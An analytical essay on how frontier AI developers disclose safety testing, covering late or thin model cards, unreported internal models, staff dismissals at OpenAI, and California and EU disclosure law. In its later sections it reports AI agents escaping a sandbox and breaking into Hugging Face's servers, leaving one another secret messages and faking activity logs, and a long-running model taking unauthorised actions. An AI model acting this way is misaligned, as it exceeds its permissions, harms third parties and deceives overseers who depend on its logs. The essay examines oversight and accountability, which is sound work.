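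The two researchers found the gap by accident. They had meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on the standard GPT-5.2, but ran it on the Pro version, which cost them $6,000. On a part that involves reading scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. They looked for OpenAI's own results to compare with theirs and found none. Their best guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the leading model for some sensitive biology tasks for about two months.

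GPT-5.4 Pro also outscored its rivals on several public benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6. It scored slightly below Gemini on expert questions when neither model could use tools. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests applied to it too.

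They later corrected their post to say that the Pro versions are probably not separate models. More likely, OpenAI runs the standard model several times on the same question and picks the best answer. It had not published separate cards for Pro versions since at least o3-pro. A commenter summarized OpenAI's apparent reasoning that if the underlying model is safe to deploy, a product that only runs it more times must be safe too.

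That reasoning holds only if OpenAI tested the underlying model with comparable computing power. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 30% of attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts and can reliably recognize a correct solution, it will succeed about 94% of the time, because the chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The same weights can therefore be below a danger level in one product and above it in another that uses more computing power.

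OpenAI explained in its GPT-5 card that it had also run biological tests on the Pro version because extra computing power could raise the scores and the standard model was near the High threshold. For later models in the GPT-5 family, the company treated biological capability as High and applied the matching safeguards, so separate biology scores for a Pro version would have made less difference to its decisions. They would still have shown outsiders how far the system was from the next threshold, Critical.

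Mahajan and the co-author would "bet significant money" that OpenAI did not test GPT-5.4 Pro as thoroughly as the standard version before release. They are guessing, and OpenAI may have run tests that it never published. This is a weaker example of testing without timely publication than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google said it had tested its model, while no one outside OpenAI seems to know whether the company tested the two versions separately.

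### The Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade

Google's equivalent of a Pro version is Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had handled earlier versions more carefully. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. Google announced Gemini 3 that November in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* and said it was giving safety testers access to the new Deep Think before subscribers. Subscribers got access on 4 December (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

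Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes the version Google released in February 2026 as "a major upgrade". It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 45.1% for the December version. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the score without tools rose from 41.0% to 48.4%. Google published these scores but no safety results.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked whether he had missed the system card for Google's upgrade. He argued that companies face bad incentives if those that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that disclose nothing "get a free pass". Google corrected its initial statement and then said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them soon. Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, was glad the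 tests existed but found both the delay and the claim that they weren't required unacceptable.

Google DeepMind published the results later that month in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The upgraded Deep Think was a mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced when subscribers began using the upgrade. The card reports a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro "focusing on Deep Think mode", conducted "following FSF protocols". This is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier position that the upgrade needed no assessment under the framework. Google may have meant that the new model triggered the assessment and the new mode did not, but for subscribers they were the same product.

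The results were fairly reassuring. Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode once Google accounted for the cost of running it, and it did not appear more capable even with a lot of computing power. Publishing these results at launch would have answered critics' main question.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing a larger problem. A model's abilities now depend on how much computing power people use to run it, so anyone willing to pay could build a system stronger than Deep Think from existing models. Brown wanted developers to test what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computing power and good supporting software. If they had, the release of Deep Think would probably not have changed the risk much.

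Mowshowitz partly agreed but did not think this excused Google. He argued that if outsiders could already build something equivalent, Google should have tested the earlier model in that form, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that a ready-made product matters even when experts could assemble something similar, because much of the difficulty is in working out how to do it. His argument seems sound, and it applies equally to OpenAI's Pro models.

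### Short cards for Google's later models

The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also gives few details, with about two pages on frontier safety. The report on Gemini 3 Pro, published three months earlier, was 25 pages long. Google DeepMind refers readers to that report for further details, but it covers a less capable model.

On a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a scale that compares its work with a human's, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold for machine learning research. But the card doesn't give the threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was.

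Mowshowitz considered the summary "way better than nothing" but still unacceptable for a candidate for the best model in the world. He said that Google had given no details of the gains in machine learning research and misalignment, but this is a little too harsh given the figures above. The card also reports success rates of almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently, but it gives no scores for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

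Google then relied on these results for other models. It released four Flash models, the smallest versions of Gemini, in 106 days, Shao reported in September (*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). In May, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) that the model had no "material increases in performance" relevant to frontier safety compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was unlikely to have reached a Critical Capability Level either.

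Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* had used the same argument for an earlier model, where it was more convincing because that model was less capable overall than Gemini 3 Pro. Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", two abilities that matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind ran extra cybersecurity tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash but published only a one-sentence conclusion that the model remained below the cyber threshold.

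By August, Google DeepMind was treating a Flash model as important enough to assess separately. In a model card for a group of audio models, it named Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash as its most generally capable models and said it had evaluated both for frontier safety (Google DeepMind, 2026).

Some developers have a much worse record than Google. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a system card. Nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

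### Disputes about cards that came out on time

Publishing a system card on launch day gives critics something to check. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early 2026. It disclosed in the card that this was the first model it had launched as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

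The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this disclosure to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the card. The public could debate this within days of the launch because OpenAI had published its determination, whereas it published none for GPT-4.1.

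Anthropic has also faced criticism over the content of a card. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula reported that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. These details matter because a model that has seen test questions during training can get misleadingly high scores. Simula found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

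### Anthropic's late tests and internal report

Anthropic's documented timing lapses are smaller, and the company disclosed the most informative ones itself. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic revealed a three-day overrun and said its staff had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities.

Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in the tests. Some had omitted basic methods, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, so the scores might have understated what the model could do. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy without changing the policy, although it thought one reading of the rules might have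 required a change.

The company had recorded the missing methods in its internal Capability Report. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and said that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. Outsiders could not check these judgments without the report, and they could not have discovered the three-day delay either, because the interval between tests did not depend on a public event. The review shows that a company can record reservations about its test results internally and that the public learns of them only if the company later decides to mention them.

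Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its Sabotage Risk Report for the model five days later. The gap is minor because, by Anthropic's account, its promise of such a report had no launch-day deadline, and because Anthropic had also written a system card for the model.

### Four kinds of failure

A single rule would not fix all of these cases. Under a strict launch-day deadline in March 2025, Google might have published the same short card sooner. A deadline would have made no difference to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI did not accept that it owed a report. Rules about content could have produced a fuller card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they would not help with a product that has no card.

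The last category in the table is probably incomplete because outsiders usually learn of unpublished tests only when the developer mentions them, whereas they can see for themselves how late a published report was. Some models appear more than once because the developer failed in more than one way.

| Failure | Cases | What is known about the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Published late | Gemini 2.5 Pro: first card after 22 days, detailed results after 34. Deep research: card after 22 days. Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade: results later the same month. | Google and OpenAI said that they had tested all three. The UK AI Security Institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. |
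| Published thin | Gemini 2.5 Pro: first card. Gemini 3.1 Pro: about two pages on frontier safety. Gemini 3.5 Flash: one sentence on extra cybersecurity tests. | Google reported tests of all three, but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge its conclusions. |
| Exempted by the developer's own classification | GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model". Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental", until Google published the first card. | OpenAI's explanation did not establish whether it had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. |
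| Never published | GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro: researchers found no separate safety results. Anthropic's 2024 Capability Report: internal, with some weaknesses disclosed later. | It is unknown whether OpenAI tested the Pro versions separately. Anthropic did run its tests, three days late and with some basic methods missing. |

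## Which decisions about unreleased or exempted models stay out of public view?

Whether a developer owes the public a safety report depends on its own answers to questions such as whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need testing. A negative answer often ends the process. Outsiders know when a model is on sale and can ask the company to explain its decision, as journalists did with GPT-4.1, but if only the company's staff use the model, outsiders may never know that there was a decision. Of the three developers, only Anthropic promises to publish any negative answers about internal models, and only for models it has already judged unusually risky.

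### Five decisions that can end the process

| Decision | Who makes it | Has the developer promised to publish a negative answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't different enough to need full testing | Anthropic (version 2.2): nobody named, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a test anyway. Google DeepMind: nobody named | No, though Google DeepMind has explained some of these decisions in model cards |
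| The framework doesn't cover the model, or exempts it | OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), in cases of doubt. Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function", for low-risk external releases | No |
| The model hasn't crossed a threshold | Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI: the SAG, subject to the leadership. Google DeepMind: nobody named | Anthropic: yes, for models within the scope of a Risk Report. OpenAI: yes, for "major" deployments. Google DeepMind: no, though it usually does so for released models |
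| The deployment isn't major | OpenAI: nobody named, so the leadership | No |
| An internal model's risks don't significantly exceed earlier ones | Anthropic (version 3.4): nobody named, though the Responsible Scaling Officer rules on how to interpret the policy | No |

OpenAI's SAG decides whether the framework covers a model, but only in unclear cases, so the question may never reach the group if the staff working on the model see no doubt. According to a footnote in the framework, when OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. If OpenAI was wrong about the original model, it could repeat the mistake with the models derived from it, and outsiders would have no published result to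 check if the original was never released.

Google DeepMind checks new versions of a model after a round of post-training. Staff consider factors such as the version's origin, size and benchmark scores, and may run lighter forms of the dangerous-capability tests. The company can publish a negative finding in a model card, as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a model it never releases may not have a card.

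Google DeepMind's framework has a larger gap for internal models. The company must fully assess a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, but that deadline doesn't apply to a model that is only used internally. Google DeepMind promises to manage risks throughout development, but only "as appropriate". Its governance function must approve certain high-risk internal uses, such as automating machine learning research, once a model has reached the relevant capability level, but the company will know this has happened only if it has chosen to run the tests.

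Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to strengthen safeguards when it was in doubt about a threshold. Under version 3.4, it doesn't have to publish anything about an internal model while it is still undecided about the model's risks. The two rules aren't direct substitutes, since one covers safeguards and the other covers publication, but only the older rule gave Anthropic a reason to resolve its doubts quickly.

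### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer evaluates a model on 1 March, lets its staff use it from 1 April and never releases it. Suppose also that Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 February, the next deadline in its current schedule. The table shows what each framework would require the developer to tell the public. It leaves out legal duties, some of which involve confidential reports to regulators.

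| Framework | If the developer finds the model significantly riskier than earlier ones | If it finds that the model is not significantly riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | No results, by any date | No results |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | An analysis within 30 days of the determination, so by 1 May if Anthropic makes it on 1 April. Also a Risk Report by 14 August, if the model is still in use | Nothing |
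| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Results if OpenAI considers the internal deployment "major", with no deadline | Results only if the deployment is "major", which is less likely |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Nothing | Nothing |

If the model had met the standard for full testing on 1 March, Anthropic would have aimed to reach a decision by about 1 April under version 2.2. Staff, and probably part of the US government, would have learned about the results. Anthropic promised to publish only its plans for current and future assessments, and it expected to update those plans at least every six to 12 months. Readers of those updates might have learned that Anthropic was testing a model, but not how the model did.

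Under version 3.4, Anthropic makes the public a firmer promise. The 30-day period applies only to models already in internal use, so it could not start before 1 April, even if the results on 1 March were alarming. It would start later if Anthropic took longer to make its determination.

The public might learn nothing if staff stopped using the model early. Suppose they stop on 30 June, and Anthropic concludes in July that the model was significantly riskier than its predecessors. The 30-day rule would no longer apply, because the model would no longer be in internal use. The August Risk Report would not have to cover it either, since the report needs to cover only internal models in use on its coverage date, which would be 15 July at the earliest. Another clause requires Anthropic to review decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between Risk Reports, and it was probably meant for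 cases like this. Read literally, however, it would not apply here, because a model is in scope only if staff are still using it on the coverage date.

If OpenAI's framework covered the model, a Capabilities Report would have to reach the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) before 1 April, but that requirement would not set a deadline for telling the public about it.

Google DeepMind's governance function might have to approve high-risk uses of the model, and the company might inform governments of a severe risk, but it would not have to tell the public anything.

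The decision about whether a model needs an analysis clearly changes what the public learns only under Anthropic's current policy. Outsiders don't see the cases in which Anthropic decides that an analysis isn't necessary, though that decision will often be correct, since companies train many experimental models that are much like their predecessors.

### Unreleased models in 2026

OpenAI published mathematics by an unreleased model in October and December 2026, and in October Anthropic described work by an internal Claude model. Publishing a model's work does not by itself require a safety report under either company's framework. OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether its own use of the model counted as a major deployment. Anthropic's would depend on whether it had determined that the Claude model was significantly riskier than every model it had already publicly analysed, including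 the unreleased Model 2.

A new theorem is good evidence that a model can reason well, but readers can't learn from it what the company decided about the model's risks. When a company announces such work, it could easily name the safety document that covers the model or state that it found no need for a new one.

OpenAI disclosed more about one of its internal models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

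OpenAI explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. For example, suppose a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. A 20-step test would reveal the problem about 2% of the time, but a 1,000-step task would include at least one such action about 63% of the time. A company could therefore test a model honestly and still miss the problem. If OpenAI had kept this episode to itself, other developers that relied on similar tests would have missed a useful warning.

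OpenAI also discussed Astra before releasing it. It gave its early warning of 7 August because it thought transparency with the public and with people who work on safety and security was important. It gave many more details 11 days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development.

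OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra also remained paused until they could meet stricter security rules, including separation from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its earlier monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. After its determination about Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all of that model's tool use. Staff who receive a high-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored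 activity.

The determination had large practical effects well before the release on 3 September. OpenAI told the public about those effects and its own uncertainty without explaining how to carry out an attack. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. That revision would be a good opportunity to specify which internal deployments it will report.

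OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. At that stage, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour, so it could report results when staff begin using the model.

The long-running model and Astra became public because one had failed and the other might have crossed a threshold, so they are poor evidence of how often developers decide that there is nothing to report. Anthropic came closer to publishing such a decision in its August Risk Report, where it said that Model 1, which was unreleased, was broadly similar to models it had already described.

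### Who sees the results inside the company?

Developers show some people unpublished results. At least 200 Anthropic employees get each complete Risk Report, and some of them can probably recognise a weak argument. But a Risk Report doesn't have to cover a model that Anthropic has judged unremarkable.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised its staff summaries of its Capability Reports, whether or not it released the models. If it fully tested a model, found it safely below every threshold and kept it in-house, employees could still expect to learn the result. Version 3.4 gives them no equivalent right to a document about such a model, although it requires Anthropic to tell the public more about its riskiest internal models than version 2.2 did.

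Anthropic must regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust on plans and developments related to Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests and risk analyses, so the Trust may hear about a model that Anthropic later leaves out of the reports. The Trust can also request an external review, but the policy describes this as a review of all or part of a Risk Report, so it isn't clear that the Trust could have a reviewer examine a model that no report covers.

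OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. But an employee has to know a model exists before asking about it, and if staff never referred the model to the SAG, there may be no recommendation to summarise. The board committee that oversees these decisions has no stated duty to publish its findings.

Governments mostly hear about a model when its developer finds that it needs stronger protections. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government covered only such models, and the governance commitments in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer include it. The main exception was in version 2.2, which said Anthropic expected to share test details of unreleased models with the government. Those details could have included results suggesting that a model didn't need stronger protections,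 so an official might have been able to check that conclusion.

Employees who think a decision was wrong can complain. Anthropic employees can report possible breaches to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect complainants from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI employees can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Google DeepMind mentions only "escalation procedures", and a GovAI member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

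The public may not hear about these complaints. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under version 3.4, the company must notify the board if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

Complaints are also a weak remedy for disputes over vague words. Suppose an employee believes an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors and a manager disagrees. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to interpret the policy, so if the officer sides with the manager, it is hard to claim that Anthropic broke a rule, even if the employee is right about the danger.

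### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal checks also depend on staff who are willing to disagree with their employer and who know what they may share with outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October. The three published a letter a week later.

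Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who describe their jobs in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, had worked close to decisions that outsiders rarely see. Korbak had looked into why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni worked on alignment tests and on the same kind of monitoring. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

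OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies, but did not disclose the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and added that its work required a high degree of trust.

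The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she no longer needed it, although she had asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

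The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site that published an article on the subject on 1 September. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the stated reasons for the dismissals pretexts. OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

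Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides agree that the reasons OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang concerned their access to information or how they shared it. They disagree about whether the conduct was improper and whether it was the real reason. A company that gives its safety staff access to dangerous or confidential material must be able to dismiss someone who misuses it. If the three had broken confidentiality rules, OpenAI might have good reasons not to describe the material involved.

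OpenAI could still explain in general terms which rules the employees had broken. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three oversight bodies, including the SAG, and warned that other employees now had to guess "where the line is". OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. If they were, a short explanation would reassure staff that they can still discuss an unreleased model with an authorised outside evaluator. Without one, some may stay quiet even if OpenAI's account is accurate, and the company would lose warnings that its own framework encourages staff to give.

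### Can a company publish a decision and keep its secrets?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what they know about a model. Hazardous details could help an attacker, and test results may reveal how a company trained the model. Anthropic also cites its contracts with third parties.

These reasons mostly justify withholding the evidence for a decision and are much weaker grounds for withholding the decision itself. A developer could publish a notice that on 20 March it assessed an internal model, found that its risks did not significantly exceed those of the models in its February report, and obtained the chief executive's approval. The notice would contain no dangerous instructions, training methods or confidential contract terms. Anthropic already does something similar in its Risk Reports, where it discloses that each redaction exists but not the redacted text.

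OpenAI's announcement about Astra went further, because it concerned a dangerous capability in a named model that the company was still evaluating. The company published its doubts before a final determination, though it could have argued for waiting.

A developer could publish its determinations in batches every three months, without naming the models. It might reasonably object to publishing each one on the day it was made, because that would reveal that a new model exists. Rivals could then work out how often the developer finished training a strong model and when it might launch the next one, and thieves might target the model before it was secured. For an especially valuable model, the developer could delay publication until its security measures were in place.

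A dated record would be useful even though readers can't verify a bare negative answer and some might find it more reassuring than they should. If a model later caused an incident, investigators and journalists could see when the company had judged it unremarkable and which earlier models it had used for comparison. People also don't currently know how many assessments a company makes. If it reported 40 in a year with no positive findings, they could ask whether it had set its standard too high.

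A harder problem is that a company could avoid the record by never formally determining whether a new model is significantly riskier. If staff began using the model without anyone asking that question, there would be no decision to publish. A rule would therefore have to start from an event the company can't easily put off, such as the first day more than a small test team uses the model. The company would then have a fixed period to record its answer, even if that answer is "we have not decided yet".

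## What must developers now disclose by law?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they release it. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such deadline. The European Union requires a more detailed report, but developers send it to a regulator instead of publishing it. A New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws don't give the public a right to see test results for models that are never released, although California officials now receive summaries of some of those results.

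| Duty | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Release day | $1 million per violation |
| California: summary of internal-use assessments | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | $1 million per violation |
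| California: incident report | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | The same office, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| EU: Model Report | Release of a model with "systemic risk" in the EU | The European AI Office | Release day, with some extensions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
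| New York: incident report | A developer's determination that a safety incident has occurred | The state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord: outside auditors | A voluntary agreement | No publication deadline | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

### California's report on release day

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

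A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. It must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework. A system card satisfies the law if it contains all of this.

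A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

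SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under this rule, Google could not easily have used the "experimental" label to postpone its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it had given the model to all its free users. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 merely by pointing to its stronger models, because coverage depends on the amount of computing power used, which outsiders usually can't check. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and consider whether people outside a company can verify which models the law covers.

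The developer has more discretion over updates. It must explain in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified", but the law doesn't provide a standard. A product like OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro may not count as a modified model. If it only runs an existing model several times and picks the best answer, OpenAI has arguably not modified the model, even though the product can do more than the model alone.

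A developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its own framework, so a company with a less demanding framework has less to report. An analysis of an earlier draft, prepared for the California Assembly, similarly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. The enacted law also sets no minimum length for a summary, so a table of scores would probably be enough, and a few sentences might be too.

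SB 53 is stricter about redactions than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require the company to mark or explain them. Under SB 53, a developer may remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But because SB 53 requires only summaries, a company can often leave out an awkward result without redacting anything.

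### What California officials learn about internal models

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

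This requirement adds significantly to the voluntary frameworks. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind assessed a dangerous model and kept it in-house, a state official should normally learn of the assessment within about three months, though the public might not. The main weakness is that the developer must summarise "any" assessment of the risk from a model's internal use, so if it hasn't done one, it has nothing to summarise.

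The law partly addresses this by requiring each framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use, and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must follow its framework, but it still decides how much use is extensive and how thorough an assessment should be.

The public won't learn how many of these summaries the state receives, either. The annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 covers critical safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form, but not assessments of internal use.

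### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. These include catastrophic harm, as well as injuries or deaths that result from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because the incident did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the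 law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is debatable. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception the test was not designed to elicit. But such an incident is reportable only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the state could reasonably have concluded that this one did not.

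A report would have gone to the state in confidence, so the public would not have seen it anyway. People learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might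 still be necessary. Monitoring would give developers more information about unreleased models, but the public wouldn't see it unless California also changed the reporting rules.

### The EU's confidential report

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so they can use their compliance with it as evidence that they comply with the Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU rules can cover models that SB 53 does not.

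Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the signatory gives the results of its risk assessment, describes its safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version first.

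The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. The Code requires a signatory to publish a summarised Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. In practice, the developer first judges what is necessary, and the AI Office is much better placed than a journalist or researcher to challenge that judgment because it has the full report.

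The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, or 3% of turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most about 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

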